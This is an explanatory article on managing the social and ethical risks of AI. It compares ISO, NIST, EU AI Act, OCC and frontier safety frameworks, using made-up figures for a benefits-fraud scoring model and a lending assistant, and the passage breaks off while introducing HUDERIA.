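# AI risk management that covers social and ethical harms as well as technical failures

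## What risk management is, and what social and ethical harms add to it

Risk management is the organised work of finding out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how likely and how serious each possibility is, acting on the ones that matter most, and checking whether the action helped. Banks, hospitals and airlines have done it for decades. Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or use systems from other suppliers, now do it too, usually by following a published set of procedures called a framework.

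Much of this work concerns technical failures, such as a model giving wrong answers, breaking down on unfamiliar data or being breached by an attacker. Some frameworks also cover social and ethical harms such as discrimination, manipulation and the loss of rights. Those harms can come from a system that works as its engineers intended, and the usual procedure handles them less well than technical failures.

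### The cycle

The most general version of the procedure is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes under the title *Risk management* (2018). ISO wrote it for organisations of every kind and for any type of risk. Suppose that a city's benefits office wants a model that scores each claim for the chance that it contains false information, so that investigators know which claims to check. Under ISO 31000 the office would go through these steps:

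1. **Set the scope, context and criteria.** The office decides which system and which uses it is assessing, and how much harm would be too much.
2. **Identify the risks.** Staff list what could go wrong, such as missed fraud, leaked records or honest claimants under investigation.
3. **Analyse them.** For each item, staff estimate how likely it is and what would follow from it.
4. **Evaluate them.** The office compares those estimates with the criteria from the start and picks out the risks that need action.
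5. **Treat them.** It chooses measures and puts them in place. Dropping the model is one of the options.
6. **Monitor and review.** Staff watch what happens once the model is running, and go back to any earlier step that no longer fits.

ISO 31000 uses "risk assessment" to mean identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Throughout the risk management process, organisations also consult the people concerned and keep records. The 2018 edition puts more emphasis than the previous one on repeating the steps, because new experience can overturn an earlier judgement at any of them. The standard is guidance, and ISO does not offer it as a basis for certification. A third edition has reached the committee draft stage.

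### The basic terms

The benefits office example also illustrates the main terms. *Harm* is damage to a person, a group or society, including damage to rights. An honest claimant might go six weeks without rent money because the office has stopped the payments. A *hazard* is a condition of the system or its use that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. For example, the model may score one group of claimants too high because it learned from old investigations that concentrated on that group. Writers with a background in cybersecurity would call this a *threat*, their word for anything that could cause harm, including a thief who wants the claimants' records.

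A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. At this office, the vulnerability is that payments stop automatically when the model flags a claim. A *control* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less serious, such as a rule that a caseworker must phone the claimant first. Assessors often measure vulnerability by looking for missing controls. *Risk* is the combination of how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Here, some risk remains because a caseworker in a hurry will sometimes confirm a wrong flag. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect their designers assumed, so the office has to observe its residual risk in practice and cannot just work it out on paper.

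ISO itself defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stays closer to the definition above. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. According to NIST, those who can suffer the consequences range from individuals and communities to society and the planet.

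### Where the frameworks came from

The definitions differ because the frameworks come from several fields, including information security. NIST published a guide to assessing security risks in 2002 and revised it in 2012 as the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. NIST lists its main factors as threats, vulnerabilities, the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability, and the impact on "missions and business operations", so the organisation doing the assessment is also the one that stands to lose.

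Product safety deals with risks to people outside the manufacturer, such as someone using a power drill. ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set out the approach in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. The drafter, or the manufacturer, works out who will use the product and how they might misuse it, identifies each hazard, estimates the risk to those users, and reduces it until it is tolerable. In this tradition, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

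The third source is impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely effects on people and society, usually done before the system is used. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, give two examples. European data protection law requires one before high-risk processing of personal data, and since 2019 Canada has required federal bodies to complete a scored questionnaire before they automate a decision about people.

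The EU's AI Act uses the tools of product safety law, including technical standards and the CE mark. Unlike other product safety rules, it also aims to protect fundamental rights, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out.

### A system that meets its target and still harms people

Irigoyen and colleagues found that published lists of AI risks commonly divide them into technical and non-technical risks. Some made-up figures for the benefits office show why the division matters. The office has asked for a model that is right about at least 90 per cent of its 10,000 claimants. The claimants are in two groups, and 5 per cent of each group have made a false claim.

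| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| False claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| False claims that the model flags | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Honest claimants that the model flags | 380 | 380 | 760 |
| Share of claimants the model gets right | 94.25% | 80% | 91.4% |

The model passes. It catches the same proportion of false claims in both groups, and an engineer looking for a malfunction would find none. But it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest claimants in group B, against 5 per cent in group A. The overall figure hides this because group A is four times as large. (Accuracy is a weak target here in any case: a model that flagged nobody would be right about 95 per cent of claimants.)

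If the office adds a control in which caseworkers phone everyone before stopping a payment, and they clear three out of four wrong flags, 190 honest people still lose their payments, 95 in each group. An honest claimant's chance of losing the payment drops to 1.25 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B. An assessment that recorded only the total would show a success, because the control removes three quarters of the risk, but an honest person in group B is still four times as likely to lose the payment as one in group A.

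Engineers may still be able to reduce social harms, and might well narrow this gap with better data. Social harms differ from technical failures in what counts as a failure. A technical failure is a departure from the specification, whereas here the specification itself left something out. Investigators working without the model may also have been just as lopsided. NIST notes that a system meant to replace human judgement needs a human baseline for comparison, and that such baselines are hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

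### Where the ordinary cycle comes under strain

The benefits office carries out the assessment, but the claimants lose the rent money. ISO 31000 is a guide to managing "risk faced by organizations", so under its definition a claimant's loss counts only as far as it affects the office's objectives. ISO's definition of a stakeholder does include anyone affected by a decision, and the office could make fair treatment one of its objectives, but nothing requires it to. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observed that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and that managing risks to those objectives differs fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals. The European standards bodies have taken the same view in their draft standard for the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *AI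 Risk Management* (2026), which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes the management of risk faced by organisations.

Company filings give some idea of what organisations report when they are asked about risks to themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. The researchers then read the AI passages in 50 companies' filings. On average, a filing had eleven sentences on legal risks from AI, eight on competition and five on risks to society, a category that included cyberattacks and fraud, where the victim may be the company itself. None of the 50 mentioned environmental damage from AI or workers losing their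 jobs to it. US law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to the company or its securities, so these omissions do not prove that the companies ignore such harms internally, but they do suggest that a procedure will identify few harms to outsiders unless it requires people to look for them.

A second difficulty is that harm depends on how a system is used. Suppose another city buys the same model but, where the first office stops payments, sends a letter offering help with the form. The model makes the same errors, but they do far less harm. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, often does not know which use its customers plan. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not realise that its use carries risks the provider never considered. NIST describes both problems and warns that laboratory measurements may differ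 from what emerges in real settings. Product safety partly addresses this with the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers any use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The European draft keeps this concept, though it is demanding for a provider whose customers each build the model into a different workflow.

People also disagree about what counts as harm, and this may be the hardest difficulty because more data will not settle it. Product safety began with a narrow definition. The one ISO and IEC used in 1999, still on record in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, covers "physical injury or damage to the health of people" and damage to property or the environment. The 2014 guide drops the word "physical" but does not mention rights. It defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society",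 which works fairly well for broken arms, because people argue about how many are acceptable but hardly ever about whether a broken arm is a harm. At the benefits office, people may disagree about what the harm is. A manager may count the 190 people who wrongly lost their payments, while a claimants' association may count all 760 who had to answer a false suspicion. Neither has miscounted, and the office has to choose which harm to count when it sets its criteria, before any analysis begins.

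Published work also differs on whether to include social and ethical harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a list of risks that includes emotional dependence on AI systems and the loss of human agency when people hand over key decisions. *Astra* (2026), a framework for AI safety, excludes digital addiction, declining mental abilities and disruption of the labour market because they are "ill-defined" and technical work alone cannot solve them, though it also ranks them among the gravest risks that AI poses. Excluding them is a defensible way to keep a technical document manageable, but an organisation that uses only this framework will not assess them. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is itself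 contested and shaped by whoever has the power to define it.

### Two meanings of "social threat"

The phrase "social threat" has two senses in this literature, and confusing them leads to the wrong controls. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça and colleagues, 2024) uses it for possible sources of harm to people and society: bias and discrimination, unfair decisions, inequality, misinformation, lack of transparency, and addiction. In cybersecurity, "social" more often describes a method of attack. For example, a criminal sends a caseworker a fake email to obtain a password (phishing), or phones pretending to be from the IT department. The immediate target is the organisation, and the remedy is to tighten access and train staff, but that training would not help the 380 honest people in group B.

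Polemi and colleagues do not separate the senses themselves. In their section on social mitigation, they name bias and transparency as problems, but most of their proposals concern attackers: research into attackers' motives and psychology, joint exercises for attackers and defenders, and digital "clones" that imitate an adversary. These may be useful against sabotage, but a model can be biased without anyone attacking it.

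Their account of the field's problems has held up better than their proposed solutions. They reported that, as of 2024, work on AI risk management paid little attention to human factors and offered no metrics for social threats. NIST and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had both called for more research on human factors. They added that standards on social responsibility existed but were not part of the steps of AI risk management, so organisations had little help in choosing non-technical controls.

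The claim about metrics was too sweeping even then. Polemi and colleagues' own table of common measures includes four for fairness. One of them, the statistical parity difference, compares the share of each group that receives a given result. At the benefits office, the model flags 8.75 per cent of group A and 23 per cent of group B, a difference of 14.25 percentage points. By 2024, an assessor could therefore measure one kind of bias, but would still have to judge how large a gap is acceptable. The table has no measure for inequality across society, misinformation or addiction, so the claim was fair for those harms. NIST had made a similar point about AI risk in general a year earlier, citing a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods".

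Later reviews found some progress but much of the same imbalance. In 2025, Mehrotra and colleagues found that conferences devoted to social and ethical questions still prioritised technical precision over those questions. In 2026, Irigoyen and colleagues described plenty of methods, many of them covering ethical and social risks. They judged that the methods often remained theoretical or limited to one domain, with little testing across different kinds of organisation.

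## Choosing among the main frameworks

Most published frameworks follow a cycle much like the one in ISO 31000, so comparing their steps hardly helps an organisation choose. They differ far more in whether anyone can enforce them, whose harms they cover and what documents they require. Organisations can also combine them. The benefits office could organise its daily work around a voluntary US framework, but if the city were in the EU, the office would also have to comply with the AI Act.

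### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is free, voluntary and written for organisations of any size or sector. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, but NIST cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it. The framework covers harms to a wide range of people. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as "rights-preserving" and lists fairness among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security and privacy.

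*AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of NIST's framework, sorts 72 outcomes into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST does not intend the list as a checklist, and organisations may carry out the functions in any order. However, NIST expects most to start with Govern, move on to Map, and return to each function as the system changes.

Govern applies to the whole organisation. The benefits office would keep an inventory of its AI systems, train its staff and make its senior managers responsible for decisions about AI risk. It would also need a plan for retiring the model safely and a way to collect and use criticism from people outside the team that built or installed it.

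Map concerns one system in its setting. The office writes down what the model is for, which laws apply, who will use the scores and what the office is assuming. It then identifies the effects on individuals, groups and society, and estimates how likely and how large each is. Evidence can come from similar systems elsewhere, public incident reports and outside feedback. By the end, the office should know enough to make a first decision about whether to use a model at all.

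Under Measure, the office tests the model before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to actual use. Fairness and bias have their own entry, under which the office would find the gap between groups A and B. Privacy, security and environmental impact also have their own entries. NIST also asks for a record of any risk that the organisation cannot or will not measure. This is useful for social harms, many of which have no agreed metric and could otherwise go unrecorded. Another entry covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against results, and the organisation is supposed to use those reports when it evaluates the system.

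Under Manage, the office decides whether the project should proceed, ranks the risks, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It considers alternatives that do not use AI, makes someone responsible for switching the model off if it does not perform as intended, and tells affected communities about incidents. It also documents the residual risk for users and for any organisation that later acquires the system.

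An office that did all this would know a great deal about its model's social effects, but it could still judge them tolerable and do nothing. NIST does not prescribe a "risk tolerance", its term for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives (similar to "risk appetite" in other frameworks). It advises stopping development or use when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harms are already occurring, but the organisation decides what is unacceptable. NIST also says assessors should consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation with a high tolerance may need to consult fewer of the people affected.

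Organisations may select just some of the 72 outcomes in NIST's framework, so one that selects only those on reliability and security can still say it uses the framework. NIST acknowledges that the framework alone will not create the incentives or culture that risk management needs.

### The July 2025 instruction and the draft successor

The White House published an AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to a notice NIST has added to the framework's web pages, the plan tasked NIST with revising version 1.0 "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

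How much this removes depends on how broadly NIST reads it. None of the 72 outcomes mentions misinformation or climate change by name. The outcomes on diversity are the clearest candidates for removal, but several of the most important outcomes on social harm use none of the listed terms.

| Entry in version 1.0 | Subject | Does the instruction name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 and 3.1 | Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in risk work; diverse teams | Yes |
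| Map 1.2 | Demographic diversity among the people who study the system's context | Yes, in part |
| Map 5.1 | Likelihood and size of effects on people and society | No |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | No |
| Measure 2.12 | Environmental impact | Not directly; it names only climate change |
| Measure 3.3 | Complaints and appeals by affected communities | No |

The diversity entries have a practical purpose. NIST argues in version 1.0 that a diverse team shares its assumptions more openly and so has more chances to notice problems. At the benefits office, someone who has lived on benefits may see at once how a stopped payment affects a household, while an engineer might record it as a delay. Deleting these entries would not remove the duty to look for social harm, but it could make the search less effective.

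On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people, but the US government now uses the term more loosely. A US bank regulator, citing Executive Order 14434 of 2026, defines it as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. That definition includes the benefits office's simple scoring model.

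The graphic that NIST published with the announcement shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so users of version 1.0 will probably recognise the outline. The functions' names do not show how the draft treats social harm, because version 1.0 covers it mainly in the entries beneath them. The new version number indicates a major revision, since under the rule NIST set in 2023 the first digit changes only for one. An organisation considering the new version can check each entry in the table above against it and, because the framework is voluntary, keep any that the final text drops.

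### Three ISO/IEC standards that fit together

ISO and IEC have published three complementary AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and internal audits through which an organisation controls its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on the risk management process, adapting ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the two guidance documents.

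Suppose the company selling the fraud model wants a certificate. It builds its management system to meet 42001, which requires it to assess and treat risks, and to assess the model's impact on people. For the risk assessment, it can use the method in 23894, along with that standard's lists of AI objectives and sources of risk. For the impact assessment, it can use 42005, which covers when to do one, whom to involve and what to record. The company then uses the findings about claimants in its risk assessment.

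ISO/IEC 42001 addresses social harm mainly through its impact assessment, which clause 6.1.4 covers. A crosswalk on NIST's website, a table matching NIST's framework to the standard, pairs the NIST entry on a system's purposes and effects with this clause and with guidance on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. Clause 6.1.4 is one of the standard's main requirements, so a company that wants certification cannot skip it, but the company may leave out controls in the standard's annex if it gives reasons.

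A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but not that a particular model treats people fairly, because 42001 sets no limit on error rates or on differences between groups. The company could follow its procedures, document the effect on group B and still sell the model. The JRC's objection that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI also applies here, although the impact assessment partly addresses it. A buyer that cares about social harm should ask to see the impact assessment as well as the certificate.

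### Articles 9 and 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. For "high-risk" systems, it splits the assessment of social harm between the provider, under Article 9, and some deployers, under Article 27. This category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The benefits office's model would very probably qualify, because the office uses it to help decide whether people keep their public assistance.

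Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a documented risk management process for as long as the system is on the market or in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update its estimates with data from systems in use. Following the order used in product safety, it first removes or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for those it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not define an acceptable level.

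Article 9(3) confines Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. In the benefits example, the gap between groups A and B clearly falls within this limit, since the provider can collect better data, change the score at which the model flags a claim, or publish the error rates for each group. Automatically stopping payments is a borderline case, because the office chose that rule but the provider could warn against it in the instructions. A shortage of caseworkers to phone claimants falls outside the limit. The risk that honest people stop applying for benefits because they fear an investigation probably does too.

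The limit is sensible because a software company cannot, for example, hire caseworkers for a city. But it excludes risks that the provider can do nothing about, however serious they are, so the provider's risk file may omit a grave social harm that arises from how an institution uses a system. Article 13 partly makes up for this by requiring the provider's instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

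Article 27 picks up some of what Article 9(3) leaves out. It requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
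- the arrangements for human oversight, which Article 14 requires the provider to make possible
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. If it has already done a data protection impact assessment, it can build on that. The benefits office's assessment would have to include the shortage of caseworkers.

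The Article 27 duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risk in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that buys a high-risk hiring tool has other duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system, but it does not have to assess in advance whose rights the tool might harm, even though the tool could affect thousands of applicants. A voluntary assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 would fill that gap.

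The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for the sensitive uses in the annex and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 27 covers only the annex uses, so its deployers can plan around the December 2027 date.

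The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a technical standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to go with Article 9. Once they have adopted a final version and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft gives no such protection. Providers can use it to prepare, but they should expect changes and keep their own record of how they meet each part of Article 9.

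### The document for US bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued the bulletin *Super Intelligence* on 4 November 2026. *Super Intelligence* helps OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably still read it closely. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework indicates what examiners may consider.

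The document has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also consider whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers and how sensitive the data are.

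The OCC sees AI as adding to risks banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, so examiners should not treat it as a separate category and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. This avoids a second bureaucracy but affects which social harms a bank is likely to notice. Harm to a customer fits the existing categories well, because it can breach a law or oblige the bank to pay compensation. Harm to people who never become customers, such as residents of a district where loans slowly become harder to get, fits less easily unless a law already covers it.

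Averages can also mislead a bank, as they did the benefits office. Morrison Foerster's summary of the monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A moderate disadvantage for one group of customers isn't a rare event and doesn't show up in an average, so a bank would have to compare groups to find it. However, the data component includes representativeness, which could lead an examiner to this problem.

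The document's scope is narrower than its title suggests. According to a footnote, it applies more to generative AI, which produces text or other content, and to agents, which take actions. For other models, the OCC points to the model risk principles in an earlier bulletin, 2026-13. That bulletin would normally cover a conventional credit-scoring model, which turns an applicant's records into a number, and much of the concern about discrimination in lending has been about such models. The bank's legal obligations, including the law against discrimination in lending, apply whichever bulletin covers the model.

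### Frontier safety frameworks and the EU code of practice

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models also publish their own frameworks, usually called frontier safety frameworks. A company names a few dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, tests its models, and says what safeguards it will apply if a model crosses a threshold. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one. The law leaves much of the content to the company and concentrates on catastrophic risks.

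These frameworks cover harm to the public only when it is extreme. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's policy at that time centred on weapons of mass destruction and on AI that automates AI research.

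Manipulation is the social harm on which the companies have differed most. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the 2025 revision and said it would handle the matter through other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. None of the three companies set thresholds for discrimination, loss of privacy, emotional dependence or job losses. Although the companies have usage policies and other tests for some of these harms, finding a serious bias would not trigger the frameworks' safeguards. Outside groups have rated the frameworks, but a good rating for managing catastrophic risk is weak evidence of how well a company manages social harms that its framework never covered.

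The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could significantly affect the whole EU market and spread widely.

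Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code's examples of what to consider include discrimination, public mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. A provider that judges one of these risks systemic must analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable, and then report to the EU's AI Office.

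The code therefore covers social harms other than manipulation, but the provider has to judge whether they count as systemic, which it does not have to do for weapons and cyberattacks. A model that gives slightly worse career advice to women might do damage across millions of conversations, yet a provider could argue that the effect is too diffuse, or not specific enough to the most capable models, to count. Neither the code's systemic risk chapter nor any company's frontier framework would apply to the benefits office's problem, because it comes from a small model in a single city.

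### Comparison and advice

| Framework | Issuer | Does it bind? | Whose harms count | What the user produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | No | People, groups, organisations, society and the planet | A record of the outcomes it selects, such as an inventory, impact estimates and test results |
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 23894 and 42005 as guidance | ISO and IEC | No, unless a contract or other rule requires it | The organisation; also people and society, through the impact assessment | A management system that an auditor can certify, and impact assessments |
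| AI Act, Article 9 | EU | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | People's health, safety and fundamental rights, within the limit of Article 9(3) | A risk management file, tests and information for deployers |
| AI Act, Article 27 | EU | Yes, for public bodies and some private deployers | People and groups likely to feel the effects of the particular use | A fundamental rights impact assessment |
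| Examiners' framework | OCC | No | Mainly the bank and its customers | Nothing; it is for examiners |
| Code of practice, safety and security chapter | European Commission | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | The public, where the risk is systemic | A safety framework and reports on each model |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The AI companies | Partly, where a law such as California's applies | The public, where harm would be extreme | Capability tests, thresholds and safeguards |

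The choice of framework depends first on where a developer sells its system and what customers will do with it. If it sells a high-risk system in the EU, it should start with Article 9, and prEN 18228 gives a useful preview of how the standards bodies interpret that article. If its customers want a certificate, it should use ISO/IEC 42001. If neither applies, it can use NIST's framework, which is free and covers more social harms than a security standard would. A company training the most capable models also needs a frontier framework, but it should still assess discrimination, privacy and dependence separately.

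For a public body, the impact assessment matters most, because the people affected by its decisions often cannot choose another service. In the EU, a public body that uses a high-risk system will have to meet Article 27 of the AI Act in most cases, and can use ISO/IEC 42005 to help with the method. Elsewhere, a public body can do the same assessment voluntarily or use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A public body should do the assessment before signing a contract, while it can still ask the provider for error rates by group or decide not to buy.

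A bank already has a risk department, rules on models and a supervisor, and a separate AI framework could easily duplicate their work. Adding AI to the existing system makes more sense, and the bank can use the OCC document to anticipate examiners' questions. It should then compare outcomes across groups of applicants, including rejected applicants, who do not appear in customer figures. A bank that scores the creditworthiness of people in the EU will also have to prepare for Article 27 of the EU AI Act.

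A small firm will rarely have the staff for all 72 of NIST's outcomes, and NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones. It can reasonably begin with six: list its AI systems (Govern 1.6), write down what each is for and who could be affected (Map 1.1), estimate the main harms (Map 5.1), compare results across groups (Measure 2.11), give people a way to complain and appeal (Measure 3.3), and decide who can switch the system off (Manage 2.4). It can add a method such as AI_TAF later if it needs more detailed scores. It can also leave certification until a customer asks for it, but it must meet its legal duties regardless. Even a five-person company that sells a high-risk hiring tool in the EU is a provider under Article 9.

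## Setting the scope and finding the threats

Risk assessors can only find harms that fall within the scope they set. Providers tend to limit that scope to the software, which they built and can test. To find social and ethical harms, assessors usually also have to consider who uses the software, what incentives those users have, how they are supervised and how errors are corrected.

### Where to draw the boundary

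Suppose a bank buys a lending assistant that summarises each applicant's income and debts and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer makes the decision, and a refused applicant can appeal. One year's applicants include 8,000 who would repay a loan. The assistant wrongly recommends refusing 10 per cent of them, and the rate is the same in every group the bank has checked.

The table below gives made-up figures for those 800 people. The first column shows what the bank assumed when it bought the tool, and the second shows what happens in its branches.

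| | Assumed | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations to refuse | 800 | 800 |
| Officers correct the error | 400 | 80 |
| Applicants wrongly refused | 400 | 720 |
| Applicants who appeal | 200 | 72 |
| Appeals that succeed | 160 | 36 |
| People left wrongly without a loan | 240 | 684 |

The assistant performs identically in both columns, but in use nearly three times as many people wrongly go without a loan. Officers have 40 files to get through each day and have to write a justification only when they disagree with the assistant. Some also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Few people appeal because the refusal letter gives no reason, and the appeals reviewer works from the same summary that misled the officer. Testing the model alone would reveal none of this, however many applications were used. It would also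 miss a new inequality. Applicants who struggle with the language of the letter will probably appeal less, so they will lose more loans even though the model treats all groups alike.

The same pattern appeared in 2025, when an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity of the harm to the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

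*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the "AI system", which is the software, from the "AI application", which also includes the hardware and operating environment. The level at which a hazard arises helps determine who should deal with it. If the lending assistant cannot process blurred payslips, the developer has to act, while the bank is responsible for the 40-file target. However, the paper defines an AI hazard as a cause of the system's failure to maintain its "intended functionality". Developers can include fairness in that functionality, but the specification may leave it out, as it did at the benefits office.

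Even experienced safety engineers can misjudge what is inside the boundary. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed a cybersecurity expert about a car's braking system with roughly 20 sensors, each of which used machine learning. The safety engineers responsible for approving the system had told the expert, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." Crabtree and colleagues interviewed only five people, for about five hours in total, so we can't tell from the study how common such gaps are, but the example shows why an assessor should check the list of components before relying on it.

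A boundary can also be too wide. An analysis of the whole housing market would never end. A workable rule for the bank is to include everything that it or the provider can change, and everyone the decisions directly affect. That includes applicants, their partners and children, guarantors, and loan officers. The bank should also note people who might stop applying, although they will not appear in its records.

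A risk assessment that lists only a system's users can miss other people the system harms. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for its users would not have protected them.

### Whether to build the system at all

The boundary also determines which alternatives the assessors consider. If they look only at the software, they can ask how to improve it, but they cannot easily ask whether the bank needs it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) includes a set of "zero questions" about this. For the lending assistant, they would run roughly as follows:

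- Could the bank's existing scorecard and staff do the job as well, and how much risk does the AI add to what is already there?
- Will the assistant actually meet the bank's needs?
- Will its effects be equitable across groups of applicants?
- Are the available data good and representative enough?
- Does the bank have the people and money to reduce the risks it finds?
- How might someone misuse the assistant, or use it for a purpose it was not meant for, such as setting rents?

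The fifth question is easy to overlook. If a bank cannot afford enough officers to check the assistant's recommendations, it should count that against buying the assistant, since the assistant's apparent safety depends partly on those checks.

The team uses its answers to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This is difficult because the bank would get most of the benefits, refused applicants would bear most of the risks, and the method has no way to weigh one against the other. HUDERIA partly addresses this with a separate test of whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights. If it is, the team stops there regardless of the savings.

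It also matters who decides whether a product should exist. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed specialists in social and ethical risk at technology companies. Several described product teams whose performance measures rewarded launches, so the teams saw a finding against a product as an obstacle. Such a team is unlikely to conclude that its own product should not exist. The bank would do better to give the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

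### HUDERIA part by part

HUDERIA is voluntary guidance in four parts for public bodies and companies. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials a year later.

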